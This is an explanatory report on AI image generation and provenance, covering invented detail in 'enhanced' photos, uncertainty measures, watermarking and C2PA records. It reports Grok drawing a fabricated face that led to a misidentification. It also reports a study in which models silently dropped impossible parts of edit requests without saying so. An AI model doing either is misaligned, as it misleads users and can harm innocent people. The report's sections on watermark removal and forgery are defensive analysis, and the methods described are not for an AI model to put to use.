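Training data can strongly influence the detail a model adds to a picture. *FB-GDM* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained only on faces was used to restore heavily blurred pictures of other things. With this model, one established restoration method put facial features on a cat and face-like patterns on a cabin roof. The paper's own method used the same model without adding faces. A better method can therefore reduce the problem, though it can't recover detail that the blur destroyed.

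### Invented faces taken as evidence

In January 2026, a masked US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of X asked Grok to "unmask" the agent in a still from a video, and it drew a realistic bare face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the picture circulated with the name Steve Grove. At least two men named Steve Grove, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, faced public anger, though neither had any link to the shooting.

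An invented face can also make people doubt genuine evidence. After the activist Charlie Kirk was shot and killed in September 2025, X users asked Grok to enhance the FBI's photographs of a person of interest. According to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, Grok drew a different person and turned the flag design on the shirt into a white patch. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of the pictures as a "much clearer image" and later added a correction. When the authorities released the suspect's mugshot, some users compared it with the altered picture and argued that the police had the wrong man.

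These cases led Cooper and Farid (2026) to test how closely AI reconstructions match real faces. They removed the lower half of 400 portraits and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete them, and gave Grok 80 of the same portraits. A face-recognition program then scored each result's similarity to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Two real photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people of the same gender and race scored 0.04. The reconstructions fell between these scores, averaging 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini.

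Cooper and Farid also had ChatGPT and Gemini remove real masks from photographs of 91 US senators. At a threshold where 1% of pairs of strangers would count as a match, 8.1% of the unmasked faces failed to match the right senator. That threshold is too loose for finding an unknown person, because a search through a million faces would return about 10,000 strangers. At a threshold where only one pair of strangers in a million would match, 52.3% of the unmasked faces failed, compared with about 0.005% of genuine photographs. An unknown agent's face could be even harder to reconstruct, because the models may have been trained on many pictures of the senators.

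### Drawing the same thing several times

A system could show the range of its guesses by drawing several versions. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Forensic examiners regard this variation as a defect because a forensic method should give the same result each time, as Criminal Legal News explains, but it is useful for showing uncertainty. Someone shown twelve different faces for the masked agent would find it harder to believe that any one of them was his.

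Software can turn the variation into a map. It draws M versions and calculates, for each pixel p,

σₚ = (1/M) Σ (xₚ⁽ᵐ⁾ − x̄ₚ)²,

where xₚ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the value of the pixel in version m and x̄ₚ is its average. A high σₚ means that the versions disagree there. But pixels can disagree when the content doesn't. Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, note that swapping a zebra's black and white stripes changes the pixels enormously and the meaning not at all.

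Researchers tested how well differences between two pictures generated from the same prompt show that the prompt is unfamiliar to the generator. They used four generators and compared ordinary prompts with prompts for microscope images, which were probably rarer in the generators' training data. The score was the percentage of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar prompt, in which the unfamiliar prompt got the higher uncertainty. Guessing would score 50%. Comparing two pictures scored 46.6% with one measure of difference and 23.9% with another, because the pictures for unfamiliar prompts were often more alike than those for familiar ones.

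Agreement between a generator's pictures is weak evidence that a detail is right. A generator that has learned only the two-tower design for suspension bridges may draw two towers every time, even if the real bridge has three.

### Maps with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods use known examples to decide how much disagreement is too much. An early version, in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (2022), gives each pixel a range of values and adjusts the ranges so that, with a chosen probability, they contain at least a chosen share of the true pixel values.

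Few people could make sense of a picture in which every pixel is a range. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, produce a "confidence mask" instead, which marks the parts of a sharpened picture that a viewer can trust. The mask includes every pixel whose disagreement σₚ is at most some threshold t. To set t, they take n photographs whose sharp originals they have, shrink them, sharpen them again and measure the errors. They then choose the largest t for which

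(1/(n + 1)) [Σ Eᵢ(t) + 3] ≤ α,

where Eᵢ(t) is the worst error inside the trusted area of photograph i, 3 is the largest error their scale allows, and α is the average error the user will accept. The extra 3 stands for the new photograph, whose error nobody knows yet. If α is 0.1, the method needs at least 29 photographs before it can trust anything.

Adame and colleagues tested this on 2,000 high-resolution photographs of landscapes, buildings, food and similar subjects. The measured error stayed just under the chosen α. When they calibrated the mask to differences that human annotators had marked, the distrusted areas were large, though each contained a real mismatch. A measure based on blurred colour differences gave smaller distrusted areas, but it captures less of what a person would notice.

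The guarantee limits the average error across photographs, so the error in any one photograph can be much higher. Suppose nine in ten photographs show landscapes and have an error of 0.05 inside the trusted area, while one in ten shows a face and has an error of 0.5. The average is 0.095, which satisfies an α of 0.1 even though the faces are badly wrong. The new photograph also has to come from the same kind of source as the calibration photographs, so the guarantee for a mask calibrated on landscapes doesn't apply to images from a security camera.

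*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) argues that uncertainty about pixels doesn't directly show how errors affect a later decision, such as how to classify the image. For the masked agent, the decision was whether the face belonged to a particular man, and a brightness range for each pixel of his chin wouldn't have settled that.

Calibration normally needs true pictures for comparison, and *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) notes that these can be expensive or impossible to obtain. It describes a method that calibrates from the noisy pictures alone and was tested on removing noise and blur. Neither approach works for a picture made from a text prompt. The flood at Eastmere never happened, so there is no true photograph that the generated one could be close to.

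### Did the generator understand the prompt?

For pictures made from text, Franchi and colleagues propose comparing words with words. Their method, PUNC, has a multimodal model describe the finished picture, and then compares the description with the prompt. In simplified form, it calculates

recall = shared concepts / concepts in the prompt

precision = shared concepts / concepts in the description.

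If a user asks for a hospital in floodwater and the description lists a hospital, floodwater, two ambulances and a collapsed entrance, recall is 2/2 and precision is 2/4. Low recall suggests that the generator couldn't draw something in the prompt, while low precision suggests that the prompt left a lot open. The comparison also lists what the system added, here the ambulances and the collapsed entrance, and the assistant could pass that list on to the user.

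PUNC scored up to 90.8% on the microscope prompts, far above the comparison of two pictures, but only about 57% on prompts for textures. It separated vague prompts from detailed ones almost perfectly when it matched individual words, but a vague prompt is short, so nearly any description will contain words that the prompt lacks. All four generators were much older than the ones people use now.

PUNC compares the picture with the request and not with the world. A two-towered bridge matches the prompt "the new suspension bridge" perfectly well.

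### Looking up the facts first

Wang and colleagues wrote 651 prompts that require outside knowledge, such as what the dragon on Bhutan's flag looks like, and scored the resulting pictures out of 100. Openly available generators scored between 22 and 28, though they had scored about as well as commercial ones on ordinary prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro fell from 75.0 to 65.3. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 lost only 0.1 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the product's live search.

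How polished a picture looks doesn't reveal these failures. *KnowVis* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, includes pictures that look comparatively good despite critical errors. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), which tests generators at the limits of their ability, the best commercial generator, Nano Banana Pro, scored 40.0 on a relaxed standard and 23.9 on a strict one.

Searching the web is an obvious remedy, but Wang and colleagues found that it can also do harm. They compared drawing without search, searching for every possible gap, and searching selectively. The scores for one generator, Qwen-Image-2, were:

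| | No search | Search for every gap | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that need no lookup | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Prompts that need reference pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Prompts that need written facts | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Unneeded references led the generator to change things it already drew correctly, or to copy too much from the references. The figures for selective search somewhat overstate its benefit, because that method also made one picture with search and one without, then kept the better one.

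Correct reference pictures are harder to find for recent subjects. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 500 prompts about things that had just appeared in the news, such as a club's new kit, and kept only subjects for which at least half of the search results showed the wrong thing. The best existing search agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, found a correct reference for 51.5% of them. A smaller model that they trained to check the subject's identity before choosing a picture reached 67.2%. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

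A wrong reference may mislead more than a guess. If the search returns last season's kit, the picture will show a real design in accurate detail, and the assistant can truthfully say that it looked the kit up. It would be more useful for the assistant to name the reference and say which parts of the picture came from it, since the stadium behind the player may still be invented.

### Asking the user

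When the gap comes from the request, the system can ask the user about it. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes prototypes that ask questions before drawing and display their assumptions in a diagram the user can edit. For Eastmere, the diagram might give the water's depth as one metre and mark it as assumed. The user could correct the depth or decide that it doesn't matter.

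Interpreting a request carefully takes time. *T2I-Copilot* (2025), a system that works out ambiguous wording before it draws, scored 0.813 for how well its pictures matched the prompts, compared with 0.766 for a generator used alone, but took more than 13 times as long. Users also tire of answering questions, so *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to learn as much as possible from a few.

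A generator can ask users what they want, but that isn't always what they need to know. The people who asked Grok to unmask the agent wanted to see his face because they didn't know what it looked like, so their answers couldn't have made the picture more accurate.

### Declining to draw

A system can also decline to make an edit that is impossible. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, tested whether models that both read and draw images do this. They built 1,050 pairs of similar requests, with one possible and one impossible request in each pair. In one impossible request, the user asks the model to dry out "the third pond from the left" in a picture with a single pond.

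None of the eight models refused more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. When a picture had only one pond, some planned the edit as if there were three. One model dropped the impossible part without saying so in 48.1% of its responses and edited something that did exist, such as the one pond. Reminding the models that they could refuse led to more refusals, but several then also refused many requests they could have carried out.

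Splitting the work between an assistant and a generator helped only partly. One large language model flagged 38.6% of the impossible requests as impossible, but the separate generator drew a picture anyway. A product built this way would need a rule that stops the generator when the assistant flags a request.

Training worked much better. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the strongest of the eight models on about 38,000 pairs of possible and impossible requests, each with an explanation. The model then refused 93.0% of impossible requests, up from 0.4%, and wrongly refused only 0.8% of possible ones. It also completed 74.3% of the possible edits correctly, up from 68.4%. When the researchers replaced the explanations with generic refusals, the refusal rate fell to 80.1%.

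This is good evidence that developers can teach a model to decline some requests without making it refuse ones it should fulfill, but it doesn't cover the masked agent. Shi and colleagues define a request as impossible only if no picture could satisfy it. Countless pictures could satisfy "show this man without his mask", but nothing in the photograph indicates which of them is true. To cover this case, the training pairs would have to include requests like it alongside similar but harmless ones, such as removing the mask from a cartoon character.

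Models may already have some of the information they would need to show which parts of a picture are guesses. *TRAPSBench* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures and found an internal signal that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Models often answered the unanswerable questions anyway, but strengthening the signal made a model decline to answer. Nobody has shown that the same signal exists for requests to generate pictures.

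### How other fields mark conjecture

Archaeologists have long had to draw buildings of which only the foundations remain. On plans, they often draw surviving walls with solid lines and conjectured ones with dashes, so that readers can tell them apart. Under the London Charter, a set of principles for computer visualisations of cultural heritage, makers should state whether a picture shows the existing state, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how uncertain it is. They should also document the reasoning behind their choices.

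The DICOM standard for medical image files has a field that records whether a picture is original or derived from other pictures. The field helps a radiologist find the source, but it applies to the whole picture and doesn't show which parts are guesses.

Forensic guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, also relies on the original picture. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) advises examiners to use generative enhancement with extreme caution and to base any decision about a match on the unedited picture. In one example, a face-recognition search with a poor security camera image found the right person with a low score, but the same search with a sharpened version didn't find him.

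News graphics often mark uncertainty with a shape. The cone on a hurricane map widens with time because the forecast becomes less certain, though people sometimes mistake it for the size of the storm. NPR published the original Minneapolis still beside the image Grok generated from it. This takes little effort, and readers can see at once that the lower half of the face has no source in the original.

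A generator could learn to use conventions like these. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked generators to judge a claim and show within a single image whether it was reliable, false or uncertain, using symbols, labels or composition. Such a mark applies to the whole picture, so it is less informative than an archaeologist's dashes, which separate the surviving wall from the guessed one.

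### Should every picture show its guesses?

Most generated pictures are better without visible marks of uncertainty, such as dashed lines or hatching. A film-maker who generates a scene of Eastmere flooding has invented all of it, so marking the uncertain parts would cover the entire frame and tell the audience nothing. Someone restoring a blurred photograph of a grandmother to hang on the wall may also prefer a plausible face to a hatched one.

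A natural reply is that how a system marks guesses should depend on how the picture will be used, which the request often makes clear. People who ask a system to unmask, identify or enhance someone in a photograph of a crime want to learn something from the result. The system could decline to draw the hidden part, or cover it with hatching and keep the original alongside. For the grandmother, the assistant would only need to say that the details of the face are guesses.

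Uses can change, however. After Will Smith slapped Chris Rock at the 2022 Academy Awards, viewers ran screenshots through sharpening tools because they looked pixelated. According to Gizmodo, the tools produced what looked like a prosthetic on Rock's face, and a conspiracy theory emerged that he had worn a pad and the whole incident was staged. Sharpness may add to the problem because a sharper image may appear more truthful, according to Documentary.

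It therefore makes sense to treat altered photographs of real events more strictly than invented scenes, even if the user gives no sign of wanting evidence. The system could deliver a clean picture and keep the map of guesses in the same file, as a separate layer that a viewer could switch on. This would satisfy the person with the photograph of the grandmother, and a journalist could still check what the tool had added. But a screenshot would copy only the clean picture.

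## How do invisible watermarks work, and what do they survive?

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is hidden in the pixels. The best-known watermark for AI pictures is SynthID, from the research laboratory Google DeepMind. By Google's count, SynthID has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026).

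Developers can add a watermark to the finished picture, as Google does, or build it into the way the generator works.

### Adding a mark to a finished picture

SynthID uses two neural networks. The encoder changes a picture's pixels very slightly, and the decoder examines a picture and decides whether that change is present. In *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind describes how it trains the two together:

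1. The encoder f marks a picture x.
2. Software makes a random alteration τ, such as compressing or rotating, to the marked picture and to an unmarked one.
3. The decoder g classifies each altered picture as marked (+1) or unmarked (−1).
4. Training adjusts both networks so that the decoder makes fewer mistakes.

In symbols, training minimises the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

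where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference the developer will accept. A larger ε gives a sturdier mark that is easier to see. The mark can also carry a message, for example to identify the generator or to point back to a signed record of the file's origin. A longer message makes the mark more fragile or more visible, because the decoder has to recover every bit of it.

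The choice of alterations matters because neural networks often perform poorly on alterations they weren't trained on. Gowal and colleagues found that earlier researchers had overlooked some very common ones, such as small rotations and mirror flips.

They also found that automatic measures of picture quality couldn't replace human judgement. During development, team members looked at marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Outside reviewers saw one version at a time and looked for flaws. Black-and-white photographs, logos and pixel art were especially hard to mark invisibly.

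Google adds its watermark after a picture is generated, mainly for practical reasons. One decoder can then work for all of its generators, including future ones, and engineers can update the watermark without changing any generator. But if a company that adds watermarks this way releases a generator's weights, anyone who runs the generator themselves can skip the watermarking step.

### Putting the mark in the starting noise

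A diffusion generator starts from random noise, so a developer can use a secret key to choose the noise. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight generator, starts from 16,384 random numbers, about half of them positive and half negative. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains a family of methods that write the mark into the signs of these numbers. Each number is

zᵢ = sᵢ |zᵢ|,

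where the key determines the sign sᵢ (+1 or −1) and the size |zᵢ| is random as usual. To anyone without the key, the noise looks like ordinary noise, so the mark shouldn't make the pictures any worse.

To find the mark, the detector runs the generator backwards from the picture to estimate the numbers in the starting noise, then compares their signs with the key. The estimate is rough because the detector doesn't have the prompt and someone may have altered the picture. The better methods spread the message over many numbers with an error-correcting code, so the detector can recover it even if many of the signs are wrong.

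Tree-Ring, an early method of this kind, instead puts a pattern of rings into the frequencies of the noise, the broad waves and fine ripples that add up to the noise. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, another early method, reuse a fixed pattern, and Wang and colleagues note that a large collection of marked pictures can reveal it. Newer methods use a fresh, random-looking pattern for each picture.

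These methods need a generator that starts from noise, so they don't suit one that produces a picture token by token. Running a generator backwards is also slow, a serious drawback at Google's scale because Gowal and colleagues expect people and websites to check pictures for marks far more often than generators make new ones.

### Training a generator to mark everything it makes

A developer can also put the mark into the generator's weights. Researchers at Meta and Inria, a French research institute, did this in 2023 with a method called Stable Signature. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a final network then turns the result into pixels. The researchers first trained a separate network to read hidden messages. They then retrained the final network to minimise

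(errors in the message that the reader recovers) + λ × (visible difference from the original network's picture),

where λ sets how much the appearance of the picture counts. After this training, everything the generator draws contains the same 48-bit signature.

Stable Signature shows that developers can train a generator to mark its pictures with their origin. Users can't prompt it to omit the mark, and there is no separate marking step to skip. Marking pictures is much simpler than being honest about them, though, because the signature, like a visible label, discloses only their origin.

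When a company releases the weights of such a generator, people who use it unmodified will produce marked pictures, even if they don't know about the mark. But users can also retrain the generator, which can remove the mark just as retraining can remove a model's trained refusals. *Stable Signature is Unstable*, a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues, reports that further training removed the mark from a generator's output while its pictures kept their visual quality.

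### How a detector decides

Suppose a company uses a key of n bits, and its detector reads n bits from any picture it receives. The bits from a marked picture should mostly match the key. If the picture has no mark, each bit matches with probability 1/2, as if by a coin toss. When the detector reports a mark for h or more matches, the false positive rate is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

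false positive rate = (1/2ⁿ) Σ C(n, k), summed over k from h to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n.

With 64 bits, an unmarked picture has 32 matches on average. The table compares three thresholds. The last column is for marked pictures so badly damaged that the detector reads each bit correctly only 75% of the time.

| Matches required, out of 64 | False positive rate | Real photographs wrongly flagged, out of 10 million | Damaged marked pictures detected |
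|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1 in 540 | about 18,000 | 90% |
| 49 | 1.2 in 100,000 | about 120 | 45% |
| 54 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 5% |

A company can't improve both of the last two columns by moving the threshold. It needs a sturdier mark or a longer key.

A watermark detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 100 of 10 million real photographs. If one of them is a news photograph of an actual flood, the false alarm could do a lot of harm.

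Detectors may also read the same picture several times, for example at different angles in case someone has rotated it. Each reading is another chance for a false alarm. *Made to Measure* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by dividing the permitted false positive rate by the number of readings. For a detector with a 64-bit key and a limit of 1 in 100,000, one reading requires 50 matching bits and ten readings require 51. The extra readings barely raise the threshold, though they take time.

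The formula assumes that the bits a decoder reads from an unmarked photograph are like independent coin tosses. That may not hold for real decoders, since strong stripes in a photograph, for example, could push many bits in the same direction. Gowal and colleagues warn that very low false-alarm rates simulated from such assumptions can mislead, so they measure theirs on large collections of pictures. A detector would have to check about 300,000 unmarked photographs without a false alarm before its developer could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

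### Which changes do the marks survive?

The two kinds of watermark tend to fail under different changes. In *The Orthogonal Vulnerabilities of Generative AI Watermarks* (Yu and Wei, 2026), the researchers compared RivaGAN, which marks finished pictures, with Tree-Ring, which marks the starting noise. They altered pictures at 30 strengths, from barely noticeable to extreme, and counted how often a picture lost most of its mark but still showed roughly the same thing:

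| Change | RivaGAN mark lost | Tree-Ring mark lost |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening | 22.0% | 0% |
| Cropping | 22.7% | 43.2% |
| AI redraws the whole picture | 67.5% | 17.7% |
| AI replaces the middle of the picture | 66.8% | 10.3% |

When a diffusion model redraws a picture, it removes RivaGAN's faint pattern as noise. Tree-Ring's mark affects the layout of the whole picture, which redrawing usually preserves. But cropping shifts that layout, so the detector looks for the rings in the wrong place.

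These numbers are better for comparing changes to one mark than for comparing the two marks, because Yu and Wei counted correctly recovered bytes for RivaGAN but used an error score for Tree-Ring. The generator they used and both marks are also several years old.

Li and colleagues found a similar split between VINE and TrustMark, two newer methods that both mark finished pictures. VINE held up better when AI regenerated the picture but failed under the geometric changes they tested, such as cropping and rotation, while TrustMark did the opposite. So a mark's weaknesses don't depend only on whether it is in the pixels or the noise.

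One remedy is to use several marks at once. Li and colleagues drew up 7,321 sets of requirements, each with the changes a mark had to survive, a maximum false positive rate, a minimum picture quality and a time limit. A single mark, tuned for each case, met 73.4% of them. Using three marks every time met 94.5%, and software that chose the best combination for each case met 96.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from using several marks rather than from choosing the combination. The chosen combinations altered the pictures by the equivalent of only about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

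Google's own results for SynthID are better than most. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, detected 99.72% of marked pictures in a test of worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Both figures are for a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would wrongly flag 10,000 of 10 million real photographs. Google may use a stricter threshold in its public detector, which would miss more of the altered pictures. The test also covered everyday changes such as compression and filters, but those results are weak evidence of how well SynthID resists deliberate removal.

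An invisible watermark can do worse outside its developer's tests, as Meta's did. When Meta launched its image generator Muse Image in July 2026, it said that the generator's invisible watermark, Content Seal, would survive cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots, according to *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* (Yildirim, 2026). *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) reports that when Reuters then tested 40 pictures, Meta's detector recognised all the originals but missed 55% of them after reporters had cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. With so few pictures, the true failure rate for crops like these could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

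Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. But people often crop pictures this much, for instance to fit a wide scene onto a phone screen. Someone who cropped the picture of Eastmere General to show only the flooded entrance could remove the watermark by accident.

A screenshot usually resizes and recompresses a picture, and may also crop it. Together, these changes damage a watermark more than any one of them alone, so a detector that passes a separate test for each could still fail on screenshots.

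### Marks in video

Video gives a watermark more room because there are many frames to hide it in. But video files are also heavily compressed. Compression software stores most frames as changes from neighbouring frames and throws away faint detail, which is what a good watermark consists of. Every time someone uploads a clip to another platform, the platform is likely to compress it again.

Video Seal, an open watermark from Meta, uses a trained encoder and decoder much like SynthID's, and the alterations applied during training include video compression. To save time, the encoder can process only some frames and reuse the mark on the frames in between.

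The detector can combine its readings from many frames. Suppose compression has damaged a clip so badly that the detector reads each bit correctly only 60% of the time in any one frame. A single frame would then match about 38 of 64 bits, well short of the 49 in the earlier example. If the detector takes a majority vote for each bit over 25 frames, about one second of video, it gets each bit right about 85% of the time and matches about 54 bits. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but compression tends to damage neighbouring frames in the same way, so the real improvement would be smaller.

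An editor might also put a few seconds of generated footage into a real news report. Google's public detector can help find it because it indicates which segments of a video carry a mark. Rijo notes that the documents Google published with the detector give no accuracy rates for video or anything else.

### Could a good enough editor remove any mark?

In 2023, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can withstand every attacker who wants to keep the picture's quality. Their argument concerns all the pictures that would satisfy a request equally well, such as every convincing picture of a flooded hospital. It makes two main assumptions:

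1. The attacker can tell whether a picture is still good enough.
2. The attacker has an editor that makes small random changes which often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can turn any good picture into any other.

After enough edits, the result is close to a random choice from all the good pictures, and it no longer matters which picture the attacker started with. A detector with a low false positive rate can report a mark in only a small share of those pictures. So

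probability that the detector still finds the mark ≤ α + δ,

where α is the share of good pictures that the detector would flag anyway, and δ measures how far the result is from a truly random choice. As the attacker makes more edits, δ shrinks towards zero.

The editing model doesn't have to be as capable as the model that generated the picture, because it only makes small changes. An older open-weight model might therefore be enough to remove the watermark from a picture made by a company's much newer model.

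The second assumption may not hold in practice. Edits could keep producing pictures close to the original, or the quality could fall before the watermark disappears. The experiments give this some support, since Tree-Ring usually survived when an AI model redrew the whole picture. But the redrawing wasn't designed to remove the watermark, and a determined attacker would do better.

The argument shows that the attacker can get a good picture, but not necessarily the same one. That matters to someone who wants to pass off an edited photograph of a particular politician, because the face must still look like that politician's. It helps little with the fake news post, because any convincing picture of Eastmere under water would do.

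A third reply is that some of the best AI image editors add watermarks to their output. If a forger uses ChatGPT or Gemini to redraw a watermarked picture, the new version should carry a SynthID watermark too. To avoid this, the forger needs a good editor that doesn't add watermarks, and some are already available as downloadable models.

Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, and try to make attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. I think this is the most convincing reply, because most people who share a picture aren't trying to remove a watermark. The fan who reposted the film-maker's picture had no reason to. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be much better than catching none. But a large share of the people who most want to deceive will be in the 10% that get through.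 EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that internet users have already made tools that they say can remove SynthID.

### Forged marks on real photographs

An attacker can also add a watermark to a real photograph. Suppose Eastmere really floods, and a manager who ignored warnings about the drains wants people to dismiss the photographs as AI-generated. A forged watermark would give the manager evidence that looks scientific.

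Protecting a watermark against forgery can conflict with protecting it against removal. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most detectors rely on a single score, such as the number of matching bits. Lowering the score required for a match helps the detector find damaged marks but also makes it accept weaker forgeries.

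Marks in the starting noise are particularly exposed to forgery, because running a diffusion generator backwards doesn't require the key. Wang and colleagues report that a forger needs only one marked picture and a diffusion model. When they tested SemBind, an earlier defence that ties the mark to the picture's content, it still accepted up to 55.0% of forgeries that put a mark on an existing picture and up to 46.2% of those that used a copied mark in a newly generated one.

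The Tripwire-WM design stores a summary of the picture in the sizes of the noise numbers, since the watermark uses only their signs. The generator first draws a draft. A separate network summarises what the draft shows as a string of bits, and software writes those bits into the sizes before the generator draws the final picture. When the detector later finds a mark, it also recovers the summary and compares it with the picture it is checking. If a mark from a picture of a cat appears on a photograph of a hospital, the summary won't match, and the detector reports a forgery.

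In the same tests, Tripwire-WM accepted none of the marks forged onto existing pictures and reported all of them as forgeries. It accepted at most 1.8% of the newly generated forgeries. It accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures, with a false positive rate of one in a million. If heavy processing, such as strong compression, makes the summary unreadable, the detector reports that it can't verify the picture instead of calling it a forgery.

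That last feature matters because earlier tools for spotting forgeries often raised false alarms. One caught fewer than a quarter of the newly generated forgeries but wrongly flagged at least 96.8% of genuine watermarked pictures that had been blurred.

Reporting a forgery is more useful than just rejecting the mark. A detector that only rejects the mark on the Eastmere photograph treats it like any unmarked picture, and nobody learns that someone tried to discredit it. The report doesn't prove that the photograph is real, since a forger could also put a copied mark on another company's AI picture. One drawback of Tripwire-WM is that the generator has to draw each picture twice. Another is that the company has to keep the summarising network secret, without the mathematical guarantee that protects the key.

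Liu and colleagues' method puts a user's key into the starting noise and also uses it to slightly adjust the first five of the 50 steps in which the generator removes noise. The detector measures how the noise it recovers from a picture differs from the expected noise. Removal and forgery push this difference in opposite directions, so the detector can tell them apart. It was right 99.0% of the time on pictures whose mark someone had tried to remove and 96.3% of the time on forgeries. It can also locate edits, because the noise is unusual where someone has changed the picture. But whoever runs the detector must know whose key to look for, so the method is better suited to settling a dispute over who made a picture than to helping a reader check one in a news feed.

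### What a public detector changes

Until October 2026, people often had to guess which company had made a picture before they could check it. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) explains that Gemini recognises only SynthID marks from Google's tools, while OpenAI's verification page recognises only those from OpenAI's tools. On 7 October, Google announced that anyone could use its SynthID Detector, a website previously open only to selected testers. It checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Support for Apple's marks is due soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Meta is not a partner and has its own mark and detector.

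Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. If none of the files checked had a watermark, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms a day, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,000.

Opening a detector to everyone also helps attackers, who can use it to check whether they have successfully removed or forged a watermark. According to *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026), if a company keeps its detector private, the public has to trust the company's answers, but if it publishes the detector, forgers can adjust a picture until it passes.

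Google's website is a compromise between the two. People can use it to check a picture but can't examine the detector. They have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, there is a daily limit, and the terms of use forbid bulk checks by software. These restrictions should slow down an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, but they also hinder a newsroom with thousands of pictures to check. Simons objects that people without one of these accounts can't use the website.

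Ko and Kim propose adding a cryptographic proof, so that a forger gains nothing from seeing how the detector works. The company publishes a proof that it created the mark with its secret key, and anyone can check this proof without learning the key. The full check requires both the mark and a valid proof, so a forger who imitates the mark still fails because they can't produce the proof without the key.

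The proof takes an estimated 17 seconds to create and applies only to the exact pixels of the published picture, so changing a single pixel invalidates it. A routine check of the watermark alone takes 0.72 seconds and still works after common changes such as compression. A screenshot would therefore probably keep the watermark but lose the proof's protection against forgery.

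## How do signed origin records work, and where do they fail?

A watermark has room for only a short message, so it can show that a company's tool processed a picture but not what the tool did. Content Credentials can hold a picture's whole history, including which program made it, when, and what later programs changed. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

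### From assertion to signature

In C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the coalition explains how programs should record the use of AI. A program builds a record in four steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as that a certain generator created it at 14:30 on 15 March.
2. It calculates a hash of the file and stores it in another assertion. A hash is a short number that depends on every byte that goes into it.
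3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a single document, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the signer's private key.

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one pixel gives an unrelated hash, and finding a different file with the same hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Anyone who alters the picture or an assertion therefore leaves a mismatch that they can't repair without the private key.

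A program called a validator checks the record by recalculating the hashes and testing the signature with the signer's public key. To show whose key it is, the signer attaches a certificate in which an outside organisation vouches that the key belongs to, say, OpenAI or Nikon. The validator has a list of organisations it accepts and warns the user about certificates from anyone else. Without that list, a forger could create a new key and sign as a news agency.

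Each program that edits the file adds its own record, which includes a hash of the previous record. If someone changes an earlier record, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

### A generated picture that someone retouches

Suppose the film-maker generates the picture of Eastmere General under water, opens it in a photo editor and paints out a street lamp by hand. If both programs follow the coalition's guidance, the file ends up with two records:

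| | Generator's record | Photo editor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The company that runs the generator | The company that makes the photo editor |
| Actions | Created | Opened, then edited |
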